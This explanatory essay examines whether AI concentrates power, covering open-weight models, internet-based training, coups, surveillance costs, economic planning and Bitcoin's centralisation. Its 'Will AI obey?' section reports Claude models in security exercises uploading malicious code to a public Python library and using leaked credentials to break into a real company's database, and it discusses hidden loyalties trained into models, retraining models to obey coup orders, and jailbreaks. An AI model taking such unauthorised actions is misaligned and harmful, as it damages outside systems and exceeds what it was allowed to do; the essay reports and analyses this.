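The three companies do not seem unusual. In Mozilla's developer survey, 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. Open models reached production less often, however. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, eight of the ten most used models in August 2026 had open weights, and seven of those eight were Chinese. OpenRouter's customers like to compare models, so its figures probably overstate the share of open models in the whole market.

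The committee chairs compare Chinese models with Huawei's cheap equipment, which entered American phone networks and then cost billions of dollars to remove. They want to keep the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. The comparison is only partly apt, because Alibaba can't switch off Airbnb's copy of Qwen or change how it behaves. DoorDash told investigators that it could drop most of its Chinese models almost immediately, though one that is embedded in a larger system would take six months to replace. Users depend on the developer mainly for the next version. But any flaw or bias that the developer trained into a model is in every copy, and that is a better reason for concern than the chance of being cut off.

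### Who pays for free models?

Alexander puts the cost of training a recent open-weight model at more than $100 million and doubts that companies would give away one that cost $10 billion. According to the House report, leading Chinese developers already make heavy losses and rely on state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised compute. Some of their new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreigners' access to the most advanced models. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) quotes Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert who thinks that China is using state money to eliminate competition. If he is right, the free models will last only until that competition is gone.

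Projects outside the big companies need donors too. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced what it called the largest open training run in history. Anyone can inspect the code and follow progress live. By a common rule of thumb, the run needs about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, half a percent of the estimate for Grok 4. The foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife Lori donated the compute.

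Some backers of open-weight models have a commercial motive. Amazon rents out chips and Nvidia sells them, so both benefit when customers have good free models to run. Open weights are therefore more likely to last than if they relied on charity, but they also depend on the interests of companies that already dominate the supply of compute. Those companies matter to users as well, because serving millions of people takes a data centre, whoever trained the model. Developers in Mozilla's survey named the cost of infrastructure and compute as a challenge more often than anything else. A business that switches to an open-weight model no longer depends on the model's developer, but it probably still depends on Amazon, Microsoft or Google to run it.

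If developers stopped releasing open-weight models, or governments banned new releases, existing copies would keep working, but the lag would grow by a month every month. A four-month lag would reach 28 months after two years.

### Training across distant machines

Volunteers wouldn't need a benefactor if they could train a frontier model together over the internet, but the communication this requires makes it difficult. In the simplest method, every machine holds a copy of the model. For each batch of text, each machine computes from its own share how the weights should change, and the machines then pool their results so that all the copies stay the same.

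Data-centre links carry hundreds of gigabits a second, while a typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model like DeepSeek V3, with 671 billion weights, over home connections would take around 5,000 years, because it would need some 235,000 data exchanges of about eight days each. Communication also limits training in data centres, but only at a much larger scale. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* puts the limit for an efficient three-month run at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP with present technology.

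Researchers get round the problem by exchanging results less often and sending less each time. With a method called DiLoCo, machines can train alone for up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a little loss of quality. In *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), participants trained alone for 30 steps, then sent only 64 numbers from each block of 4,096, using 14 bits for each instead of 32. This made each update to the model's 72 billion weights about 146 times smaller (64 × 32/14), cutting it from 288 gigabytes to about two. Because participants sent updates only once every 30 steps, total traffic fell by a factor of about 4,400. Each machine stored what it hadn't sent and added it to later updates, so the information was delayed rather than lost.

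Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, split up the model itself, so that no participant had to store all of it. Over 40 days, 330 machines, mostly with consumer graphics cards, trained a model with 8.6 billion weights. Owners could join or leave at any time, and there were 607 departures. The run was still 63% as efficient as H100s in a data centre.

Covenant-72B is the largest run of this kind so far. As a rule of thumb, training takes six FLOP per weight per token (a word or piece of a word), so 72 billion weights and 1.1 trillion tokens come to about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. That is 0.1% of the estimate for Grok 4, which matches Alexander's figure for the largest decentralised run and the thousandfold gap that Epoch AI measured in December 2025. The share depends heavily on which frontier model is used for comparison. It would be 0.7% for GPT-5, which Epoch AI estimates at only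 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The resulting model did about as well on standard tests as Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. Each participant needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which together cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

The compute used to train models over the internet has grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. At those rates, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that volunteers can gather enough machines this decade. At its peak, Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project ever, could have supplied about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a hundred days, roughly what GPT-4 took in 2023. Adding machines also makes training less efficient. With the DiLoCo training method, going from one machine to eight wastes about a third of the compute, and a run on 10,000 machines might need six times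 as much compute as it would in a data centre.

Big companies can also use distributed training techniques, and *Distributed and Decentralised Training (2025)* distinguishes their multi-site runs from community projects that have no central control. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a possible ten-gigawatt run across a dozen sites, thousands of kilometres apart. One company could still own all the machines in such a run.

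### What is a few months' lead worth?

Having the best model matters very little for most work. A model that summarised support calls well enough in August still does so in December, and Airbnb's guests are unlikely to notice that a better one exists.

A few months can matter a great deal in cybersecurity. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. If defenders get a model of that strength six months before it becomes freely available, they can use that time to find and repair the holes. Afterwards anyone can download it and, by the House report's estimate, strip out its safeguards for a few thousand dollars. This also decentralises the power to attack, which few advocates of open weights want.

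A lag in months also does not show how fast the frontier is moving. Epoch AI's four-month lag corresponded to 8 points on its index, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If progress doubled in speed and the lag stayed at four months, followers would be twice as far behind in ability. The lag could also lengthen if a leading laboratory's models began to speed up its research.

### The comparison with personal computers

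Falling prices and downloadable models are spreading AI at any fixed level of ability, much as computers spread from the mainframe to the home. However, an Apple II's owner could write new programs on it, while the owner of a downloaded model can adjust it but can't train its successor on the same machine.

The personal computer was also good enough for much of what people wanted. A mainframe's extra power didn't help anyone write a better letter. With AI, extra compute produces better answers and lets more copies work at once, so a shopkeeper with one copy of a model still has to compete with a chain that runs a hundred thousand.

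Konwinski prefers a comparison with the internet, which stayed open because people such as Vint Cerf and Tim Berners-Lee designed it so that anyone could build on it, when large telecom and computing companies had every incentive to close it. Konwinski proposes a research commons with public and charitable funding, but concedes that its budget would not match those of the largest laboratories. Alex Komoroske, a technology executive who argues for decentralised AI in Techdirt's *Why Centralized AI Is Not Our Inevitable Future*, goes further, conceding that the centralisation of the models themselves may be inevitable. Komoroske wants people to own their data and conversation histories and be able to move them between providers. That would make it easier to leave a provider but would not increase the number of providers.

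The comparison with personal computers works best for tasks where improvement beyond a certain point brings no further benefit. Once a model on a laptop can fill in a household's tax return without mistakes, using a better one in a data centre would not improve the result. The comparison works worst for contests, including most struggles for power, because the outcome depends on having more or better AI than the other side.

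## Does AI make it easier for a few people to control many?

In a struggle for power, AI helps a ruler most where it replaces people who could refuse to help. Rulers have depended on others to carry out their orders, to report who is disloyal and to know what the factories need. AI might do all three, but the argument for each is different, and some are much stronger than others.

### Labour that can't refuse

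In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev and wanted the KGB's Alpha Group to storm the Russian parliament. Its officers refused, and the coup collapsed after three days. Anthropic's document on how its Claude models should behave treats this kind of refusal as a general check on power, because people who seize power illegitimately have needed soldiers to follow orders, officials to implement policies and citizens to comply. Advanced AI could remove that check by doing the work of those who might refuse.

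AI makes it easier for a few people to control many only if it can do enough of the work they now need others to do, and if it obeys them. It is much closer to replacing analysts, programmers and censors than to replacing infantry. That may be enough for elected leaders who weaken the checks on themselves, because they need compliant officials more than soldiers. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) notes that democracies now decline more often through such leaders than through classic coups.

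Pope's 2023 essay defends the premise that AI will obey. People influence one another mainly by what they say and teach, and Pope thinks both methods work far better on AI. An owner controls everything a model sees, and can try a thousand versions of an order without the model remembering earlier attempts. The owner can also lie to it or threaten it without penalty. In training, a developer chooses the examples and the behaviour to reward, then tests the result in millions of situations. A propaganda ministry cannot test the effect of its lessons this thoroughly. Developers can also alter a model's workings directly, while employers are not allowed to alter their employees' brains.

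Pope also expects research on controlling AI to progress faster than research on controlling people, because researchers can restore a model to exactly its earlier state and run an experiment again. Spending $50 million to control one person would be absurd, but spending it on a model makes every copy obedient.

Being able to test whether an AI model will follow orders would be especially useful to someone planning a coup. A general who sounds out fellow officers risks arrest if one of them talks. With a model, the general could simulate the coup, find which orders the model refuses, and retrain it to obey them.

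Copies of a model also don't have separate consciences. Suppose a plan needs twenty people, and each has an independent 90% chance of going along with it. The chance that all twenty comply is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If twenty copies of an equally compliant model do the work instead and always decide alike, the chance is 90%. Soldiers watch what their comrades do, so their choices aren't independent and the true difference is smaller.

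Obedient AI helps whoever actually gives it orders, and that may not be the head of government. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture*, which studies how civilian governments could lose control of AI systems, points out that rulers have always needed and feared their armies. AI makes the state more capable but leaves its leader dependent on AI agents and the companies that provide them. A developer could train a model to have a hidden loyalty, so that it served the army faithfully until a particular person told it to stop.

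Rulers used to protect themselves by dividing their forces, for example between an army and a presidential guard. A government using AI agents could keep several ways of recovering control, such as cancelling the agents' passwords, cutting power to the data centre or switching to another supplier. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* proposes testing whether any one coalition could block them all. If a single cloud company issues the passwords, runs the data centre and hosts the other supplier's models, the government effectively has only one safeguard.

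AI could also help people outside government. Models that find and exploit software flaws reduce the number of skilled people needed to disrupt a power grid or telephone network, and a plot to seize power may need only a few hours of the resulting confusion. So AI could make it easier to seize power without making the existing ruler any safer.

### Will AI obey?

Pope expected models to keep getting easier to control. But in September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security exercises. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the models online. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious code to the public library that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it. One of them leaked credentials, which the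 model used to enter a security company's database.

Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that everything was simulated. Anthropic's researchers re-ran the model from various points in the episode, adding stronger signs that the internet was real. It acknowledged possible real-world harm more often, but mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a replication, it took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

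Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case from AISI's tests, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet after testers deliberately gave it access. This behaviour therefore doesn't depend on a faulty set-up. In both cases the models ran without the safeguards that protect Anthropic's products. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in August, from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

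This should give a dictator's opponents little comfort. Anthropic found that the models had no goals beyond the assigned task, did not coordinate with one another and did not try to hide what they had done. They went wrong by pursuing an assignment too hard and explaining away the harm, traits that a coup plotter might want in a soldier. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company it recognised as real, but did so much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Such deference to authority is a safeguard only while the people giving orders act lawfully.

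The incidents do weaken Pope's claim that developers can control models by testing them. Anthropic's tests before release did not reveal misbehaviour this severe. A ruler who gave such a model control of an army couldn't be sure how it would act in a real coup, which would involve many circumstances that nobody had tested.

Another common objection to the claim that AI is controllable is that users can jailbreak models, tricking them into doing what their developers have forbidden. Pope replies that a jailbroken model is still under control, but the user's rather than the developer's. That is a fair defence, but it weakens the claim that AI favours those already in charge, because if a model obeys whoever instructed it last, a rebel with a stolen password can use it as well as a general can.

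If an AI system pursued goals of its own, the ruler would lose, but the public wouldn't necessarily gain. Barak worries in *All Watched Over* about power concentrating in the AI itself as well as in a few companies or governments.

Developers can also train models to refuse to help with illegitimate power grabs. Anthropic wants Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that such power grabs have historically required, and to refuse even if Anthropic asks for help. This could restore the check that people's refusal used to provide, but only for as long as developers want it to, because they could also train a model that complies.

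Governments may also penalise developers that limit how their models are used. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws in March, after the company refused to let the US military use its products for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Anthropic says this has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. A judge in San Francisco struck down one designation in August as unlawful retaliation, but an appeals court in Washington upheld the other in September by two votes to one. The majority accepted the Pentagon's concern that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down and cause a military operation to fail. But a model that can't shut down during an operation would also keep going if the operation were unlawful.

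The case probably isn't over. Anthropic petitioned for a rehearing in October. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicts that the full court will rehear the case, because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Obedient officials would change everyday law enforcement too. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) warns that if AI enforced every law perfectly, people could no longer resist unjust laws through civil disobedience, reform might become harder, and whoever controlled the AI agents would have unprecedented legal power. The Black students who sat at segregated lunch counters in 1960, for example, changed public opinion partly because they could stay long enough for photographers to arrive.

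### Reading everyone's messages

A government that wanted to read all its citizens' messages used to need a very large number of clerks. In a country of 100 million people who each send 50 messages a day, averaging 15 words, a clerk who read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would get through the messages of 160 people, so the government would need 625,000 clerks. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about one full-time employee for every 180 citizens, and those employees also had duties other than reading.

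Companies charge for the use of language models by the token. Fifteen words come to about 20 tokens, so the whole country sends about 100 billion tokens a day. GPT-4 cost $30 per million tokens of input when OpenAI released it in 2023. Mozilla found a sixty-fold fall in price for models of similar ability, which brings that down to about 50 cents per million. Pope thought GPT-4 was already fully able to detect forbidden opinions in people's messages.

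| | Clerks | A model about as good as GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Daily capacity needed | 625,000 clerks | 100 billion tokens |
| Assumed price | $20,000 per clerk per year | $0.50 per million tokens |
| Cost per year | $12.5 billion | $18 million |
| Cost per citizen per year | $125 | $0.18 |

The estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten without changing the conclusion. Reading transcripts of everything people say would cost more, a little under $400 million a year if they speak about 16,000 words a day, plus the cost of recording and transcribing it. Many governments could afford that too.

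False alarms are a bigger problem than the price. If the model wrongly flagged one message in 10,000, the police would receive 500,000 false reports a day. A stronger model could check each report in context. At two cents a report, this would cost less than $4 million a year. If it cleared 99% of the false reports, about 5,000 a day would remain. A democracy with independent courts could not tolerate thousands of wrongful investigations a day, but a dictatorship might, because fear of a mistaken arrest also discourages people from speaking.

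Anthropic used this kind of two-stage search on its own records while looking for further break-ins. A simple filter went through roughly 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million it flagged. The purpose was harmless, but in the past no organisation could have carried out a search on that scale. Such searches can also miss things. A smaller, hastier one in July missed one of the four incidents.

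A government also has to get hold of the messages. Pope thought collecting enough data and building the systems to process it would be harder than finding a good enough model. End-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and recipient read a message, blocks the cheapest method of collection. A government can get round it by hacking phones, requiring apps to scan messages before sending them, or banning apps that don't comply. AI inherently makes messages cheap to read, because cheaper chips and better models only lower the cost. But a government's access to messages depends on law and on the design of phones and apps.

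Access to data is easier in some places than encryption alone would suggest. Ball (2026), in *We’re sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, says that US federal agencies legally buy bulk data, and that somebody who has once linked a social media account to a shop for a discount may have revealed the identity behind it. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* concludes that intelligence agencies appear to use AI to make sense of vast quantities of public and private data, and that Britain exempts its agencies from many of its rules on AI. It suggests that this use of AI may be as significant a change as the public's adoption of the unencrypted internet in the 1990s. That seems plausible, but it is hard to check because, as Privacy International complains, intelligence agencies disclose very little about their methods.

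Facial recognition in China provides better evidence about whether AI surveillance works. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) compared 9,267 incidents of local unrest with nearly three million government purchasing contracts (figures from ScienceBlog). After unrest, local police and other authorities bought more facial-recognition technology, and the purchases reduced later unrest. The spending also helped the suppliers innovate, so political control and technical progress reinforced each other.

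The records of unrest came from a database built on news reports. A government that gets better at controlling a town may also get better at keeping its protests out of the news, in which case the true effect was smaller than it appeared. China also already had a large police force willing to make arrests based on what the cameras showed. A government whose officers might refuse would get less from the same technology.

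Governments are now using language models for surveillance. *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (Sabin, 2026) describes cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026. According to *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (2026), state-linked organisations, their contractors and commercial spyware vendors used Claude between January and July to build and run surveillance systems. Some targeted dissidents who had moved abroad, where their government's police can't easily reach them.

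Anthropic could find and stop these operations because Claude runs on servers that Anthropic can monitor. In *How Generative AI is Scaling Transnational Repression*, Pundyk, Anstis and Michaelsen (2026) call on AI companies to notify the targets and preserve evidence as well. Open weights reduce AI companies' power over their users, including secret police, so the companies could do none of this if a government ran an open-weight model on its own machines.

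### Planning an economy

Economists argued about whether a government could run a whole economy long before anyone proposed using AI to do it. Oskar Lange, a Polish socialist economist, thought that planners could imitate a market by adjusting prices until supply matched demand, and wrote in the 1960s that a computer could solve the equations in less than a second. Friedrich Hayek had already argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that the main problem was that planners would not know what to put into the equations.

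The knowledge an economy needs is scattered among millions of people. One person knows that a lorry is returning half empty, and another knows that a customer will accept a cheaper material. Some of this knowledge is useful for only a few hours, and some is hard to put into words, like a mechanic's sense that an engine sounds wrong. Hayek thought prices let people use this knowledge without collecting it in one place. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises. People who can easily manage with less then buy less, though most have never heard of the mine.

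AI can handle part of this better than Lange's computer could. Sensors and payment records can reveal the half-empty lorry within seconds, and a model can learn from recordings which sounds precede a breakdown, even if no mechanic can describe them. In 2016 Jack Ma, founder of the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, predicted that big data would give planning a larger role.

But some knowledge doesn't exist until somebody acts. Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails* makes this point about regulating AI in medicine. Cancer doctors learn how AI behaves in their clinics by using it, so a central regulator can't have that knowledge beforehand. A planner with good models could study the doctors' records soon afterwards, but it would be learning from choices the doctors had been free to make. It would have less to learn if it made those choices for them.

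People may also misreport what they know. Soviet factory managers understated what they could produce to get easier targets, and AI that checked electricity use and deliveries could catch many such lies. Finding out what consumers want is harder. An AI system could interview every citizen every week, but people say they want many things until they have to choose between them, as they do when each has a price.

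AI also makes the economy harder to plan. Firms that use it can design more products, change them faster and make more complex deals with one another. If the work of finding a good plan grows with the cube of the number of products, a planner with a thousand times the computing power can plan for only ten times as many products. Firms would also use AI to predict the plan and get around it. The planner's models would then have to predict what the firms' models would do, and those models together might run on more compute than the planner had.

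A planner could avoid that by keeping advanced AI away from everyone else, but the country would lose whatever those people would have invented with it. Planning therefore works best for a ruler who already controls nearly all AI, which makes it a poor explanation of how a few people would come to control AI. Hayek's argument doesn't rule it out, though. North Korea's rulers have accepted terrible economic results in return for control, and AI could reduce the economic harm of that choice.

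Large companies may gain more from AI planning than governments do. A retailer such as Amazon already plans the movement of enormous numbers of goods, using prices set in markets outside the company. If AI lets companies grow larger before their internal planning breaks down, economic control will become more concentrated even without a national plan.

### AI on the side of ordinary people

The same falling prices help people stand up to powerful organisations. A tenant who can't afford a lawyer can ask a chatbot to explain an eviction notice and draft a reply. Such help works best where a court or an official has to respond, and is of little use to a prisoner whose judge takes orders from the government.

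Citizens can also use AI to read what their government writes. The nearly three million Chinese contracts in the *AI-tocracy* data would come to about six billion tokens if each were 2,000 tokens long. At 50 cents per million tokens, a newspaper could have a model read all of them for $3,000. But the newspaper can read only what the government publishes or somebody leaks, while the government may be able to compel access to private messages.

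Better computer security could protect people who have reason to fear their government. Spyware relies on flaws that a phone's maker hasn't fixed, so AI that finds those flaws first makes it more expensive to spy on a dissident. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected organisations early access to its model Mythos Preview to find weaknesses in important software. Everyone who uses that software benefits from the repairs, even though Anthropic decided who got the model. The repairs don't help when a government can order the phone company or the app's maker to hand over the messages.

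Cosmos Institute puts more hope in independent institutions. A medical licensing body can refuse to certify a practice that uses an unsafe tool, an insurer can charge the practice more, and a hospital can decline to buy the tool. AI companies would then have to satisfy many bodies, which is harder than winning over one regulator. Professional bodies also protect their members' jobs, so some of their refusals would have little to do with safety. Cosmos Institute also concedes that such bodies can't change the fact that a few laboratories make the most powerful models.

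Barak thinks concentration may be the default but is still a choice, and he wants no company, government or AI system to have a monopoly on intelligence. He doesn't think a well-behaved model can substitute for democracy, and he doubts that people can reach a decentralised future by centralised means. Leaders will be tempted to hand more control to AI for economic or military advantage, and they will have real threats to point to. Barak recalls that there were real Soviet spies in the McCarthy era, and that the US National Security Agency (NSA) was dealing with real terrorists when Edward Snowden worked there, yet Americans later decided that the loss of liberty hadn't been worth it.

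The NSA example shows why the timing of the choice matters. Americans could reconsider the agency's surveillance because Snowden, a contractor, gave agency files to journalists. He was one of the many people the programme needed. If obedient AI had been doing that work, the public might never have learned about the surveillance.

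## Is cryptocurrency really the decentralised opposite of AI?

Thiel's contrast between AI and cryptocurrency began as an argument about surveillance. Debating LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman at Stanford in January 2018, he first said, "Crypto is decentralizing, AI is centralizing." CTOvision records that his line about libertarians and communists was a more ideological way of saying the same thing.

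Thiel gave his reasons in two talks in 2019. In the October talk, transcribed in Mind Matters' *COSM Speaker Peter Thiel* (2021), he said expectations about computers had swung like a pendulum. In 1969 people expected a few giant computers to run everything, in 1999 they expected the internet to break up large institutions, and by 2019 they again expected Google, and governments like it, to control the world's information. He called AI "totalitarian" because the computer would know more about people than they knew about themselves. In November, in the Manhattan Institute's *2019 Wriston Lecture* (2019), he spoke of centralised databases and the "big eye of Sauron", after the all-seeing tyrant in *The Lord of the Rings*. When an audience member asked why AI was communist, he replied that its main use seemed to be monitoring people, that it might make communism work as a political theory if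 not an economic one, and that China "loves AI; it hates crypto".

These reasons all concern rulers' power over people. Thiel told the October audience that the outcome was "not set in stone" and that a swing back towards decentralisation was the right bet.

Thiel's emphasis has since moved from the centralising danger of AI to that of the people who want to restrain it. In the 2024 interview with Joe Rogan, he made a case against racing China to build AI and thought that people with frightening predictions about AI were winning the argument. Tuddenham (2026) reports in *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears* that by October 2026 Thiel was telling a private audience in Nashville that regulating AI was a step towards a "one world government".

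The point about China is weaker than it sounds. A ruling party's preferences are some evidence of what helps it rule, but the Chinese government objected more to money it couldn't monitor than to digital money. Mind Matters (2021) noted that while China banned private cryptocurrencies, it was moving towards a central bank digital currency that would let the government see every payment. Chinese companies, some with state funding, also now publish most of the popular open-weight models. It would be odd for the government to support this if it valued AI only as a means of control.

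Boing Boing (2019) criticised Thiel himself, objecting that he was poorly placed to warn about surveillance because he had co-founded Palantir, whose software helps US immigration enforcement. Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, made the better objection that the two technologies were being presented as though no compromise between them were possible. Testing this objection requires some detail about how cryptocurrency works.

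### How strangers keep one ledger

Anyone can copy a file, so digital money needs a way to stop people from spending the same coin twice. A bank does this by keeping the only official ledger. *Bitcoin*, a 2008 paper published under the pseudonym Satoshi Nakamoto, showed how to do it without a bank.

1. A payer signs a payment with a secret key and sends it to the other computers on the network, called nodes.
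2. Some participants, called miners, gather new payments into a block. Each block includes the hash of the previous one. A hash is a number computed from a file, and the slightest change to the file changes it unpredictably.
3. Each miner keeps altering a spare number in its block until the block's own hash falls below a target. The only way to do this is by guessing.
4. The first miner to succeed sends its block to everyone. Each node checks the hash and every payment. If the miner has awarded itself 100 new bitcoins instead of the permitted 3.125, the nodes reject the block.
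5. Miners build the next block on top of the accepted one. If two versions of the chain exist, nodes follow the one that took the most work.

To reverse an old payment, an attacker has to redo its block and all the later ones, then overtake the honest miners. If the attacker has a share q of the computing power and honest miners have a larger share p, the chance of ever catching up from z blocks behind is (q/p)^z. Nakamoto calculated that to keep the risk below 0.1%, a seller should wait five blocks against an attacker with 10% of the power, 24 against one with 30%, and 340 (more than two days) against one with 45%. No wait is long enough to protect the seller from an attacker with a majority of the power.

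All this takes a huge amount of repeated work. In October 2026 miners were making about 9.6 × 10²⁰ guesses (960 exahashes) every second. At one block every ten minutes, that is nearly 6 × 10²³ guesses per block, and all but one are useless. Thousands of nodes then run the same checks on the result. A bank could keep the same ledger on a single computer, but its customers would have to trust the bank. Bitcoin's users can check the ledger themselves only because the work isn't all done in one place.

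AI training, by contrast, gives developers a technical reason to bring computing power under one plan. If ten groups each train the same kind of model on a tenth of the available chips, they get ten similar models, all worse than the one they could have trained together. Extra mining machines don't improve Bitcoin in this way. The software adjusts the difficulty of the guessing every 2,016 blocks, so with twice as many machines the network still adds a block about every ten minutes. The extra machines only make an attack more expensive, and Bitcoin's security depends on different parties controlling them.

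### Who controls Bitcoin in practice?

Mining has economies of scale too. People mined on personal computers in 2009, on graphics cards from 2010, and from 2013 on chips that only compute Bitcoin's hashes. Most mining now happens in industrial data centres. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (2025) calculates that 1.74 million modern machines would make up a majority of the network. One machine is therefore about one part in 3.5 million of the network, and with about 52,560 blocks mined a year, its owner would wait 66 years on average to win a block.

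Miners avoid that wait by joining pools, which combine their machines' guesses and share the rewards. Each pool's operator usually decides which payments go into a block, so a few pools could refuse to process someone's payments.

The Nakamoto coefficient, which the investor Balaji Srinivasan and Leland Lee proposed in 2017, is the smallest number of parties who could jointly control a network. For mining pools, it is the number needed to pass 50% of the computing power. In early October 2026, Foundry had 26.59% and AntPool 21.03%, a total of 47.62%, according to Hashrate Index's *Bitcoin Mining Pools Comparison*. F2Pool's 16.37% brings that to 63.99%, so the coefficient is three.

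The real number may be two. b10c (2025) found in *Bitcoin Mining Centralization in 2025* that several smaller pools were sending out blocks very similar to AntPool's, apparently passing on its work under their own names. Five of the pools b10c suspected appear in the October 2026 list. Together with AntPool they have 31.75%, and Foundry brings the total to 58.34%. Counting them together assumes the arrangement still exists, which outsiders can only infer.

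Other parts of the system are more concentrated. In a Cambridge survey of 46 mining firms, machines made by Bitmain supplied 82% of the computing power. According to Hashrate Index's *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Pools for 2026*, Bitmain also owns the mining pool AntPool. The best machines use 3-nanometre chips, so miners rely on some of the same few factories as AI developers do. Philpot (2026), in *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update*, estimates that 37.5% of mining takes place in the United States and 16.4% in Russia.

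Many cryptocurrency users rely on companies rather than using Bitcoin's ledger directly. Some hold coins through an exchange, a company that keeps their keys for them and can freeze their accounts. Binance handled roughly two-fifths of trading on such exchanges in 2025. Others use stablecoins, tokens that a company promises to redeem for a dollar. At the end of 2025, Tether had issued about 60% of stablecoins and Circle about a quarter, and both can freeze tokens at a government's request.

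| Part of the system | Largest shares | Nakamoto coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Mining pools, as labelled | Foundry 27%, AntPool 21%, F2Pool 16% | 3 |
| Mining pools, with AntPool's suspected partners | AntPool group 32%, Foundry 27% | 2 |
| Countries where miners operate | United States 37.5%, Russia 16.4% | 2 |
| Makers of mining machines | Bitmain 82% | 1 |
| Stablecoin issuers | Tether about 60% | 1 |

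The same coefficient is a misleading way to compare AI with Bitcoin, because a majority of Bitcoin's mining power lets its holder block other people's transactions, whereas a company with 51% of the world's AI chips couldn't change anyone else's model. By that measure, AI looks less concentrated than Bitcoin. The five leading developers together probably had less than half of the compute at the end of 2025, so AI's coefficient would be at least six.

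Bitcoin pools that together controlled most of the mining power could block payments or take back money they had recently spent, but they couldn't spend other people's coins or create extra ones, because the nodes would reject those blocks. Pools also don't own most of the machines they direct, and the miners who do can switch pools almost at once. Cambridge says this has deterred misconduct in practice.

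The best evidence that miners don't control Bitcoin comes from 2017, when companies and pools with more than 80% of the mining power agreed to double the block size. Many users refused to run the new software, and the organisers called off the change. No group of chatbot users has had that kind of veto over a developer, though people who run open-weight models can decline an update.

An attacker could also buy control of Bitcoin. Cambridge estimates that a majority attack would require $11 billion of machines and $7.3 million of electricity a day, though it expects the true cost to be far higher because nobody could buy so many machines at the normal price. A rich government could still afford it, given that OpenAI alone plans to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. A business probably wouldn't try, because a successful attack would destroy much of the value of the coins and machines it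 had acquired.

### China's ban on mining

Before 2021, China alone had a majority of Bitcoin's processing power, estimated at 65% in The Block's *Chinese bitcoin miners control 65% of the crypto network's processing power*. In May 2021 the Chinese government announced a crackdown, partly to control financial risk. Fortune (2021) reported that by the end of August China's observed share had fallen to effectively zero, while the American share had more than doubled since April, to 35.4%. The Chinese state had shut down almost all the visible industry within its borders in about four months.

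Bitcoin kept working, though losing so many machines slowed it down until the software lowered the mining difficulty. Each remaining miner then earned more, which gave miners elsewhere a reason to plug in the machines leaving China. By the end of 2021 the network ran at 168.2 exahashes per second, up from 142.7 a year earlier.

Some mining in China also survived the country's ban or returned after it. TheCCPress, citing Hashrate Index, gives China 14.1% of the total in the last quarter of 2025. The whole network then ran at roughly 1,000 exahashes per second, so miners in China had about as much computing power as the entire world had used at the end of 2020. Estimates by country are rough, because network data shows where a pool's servers are but not where its miners are. Even so, it seems unlikely that China's true share is zero.

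China's ban on mining did more to move mining to the United States than to disperse it. Fortune (2026) describes Foundry, an American pool, as the dominant operator after more than a decade in which Chinese pools led the industry. The US government now has more influence over Bitcoin than it did before the ban.

A ban on AI in one country could send developers abroad in the same way, but training is much harder to hide than mining. A mining machine needs electricity and a slow internet connection, and can work alone in a shed beside a hydroelectric dam. A frontier training run needs tens of thousands of chips connected by very fast links. People running a downloaded model on a few computers are harder to find, as miners are, and China's experience suggests that even a powerful state with extensive surveillance would miss many of them.

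### Paying for AI with tokens

Several projects try to give AI some of Bitcoin's openness by paying contributors in tokens. On Bittensor, the best known, some participants offer AI work such as answering questions or training a model. Others, called validators, score the work, and the network issues new tokens according to the scores. The network produced Covenant-72B, the largest model yet trained over the internet, so the idea has yielded more than a token to speculate on. Paying in tokens also offers open models a source of money other than donors and cloud companies.

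The sums are small by frontier AI standards. Since December 2025, Bittensor has issued about 3,600 tokens a day. At an assumed price of $300 each, a year's tokens would be worth $394 million, or 0.8% of OpenAI's planned spending on compute in 2026. More than a hundred projects share these tokens, and their value depends on people continuing to want to buy them.

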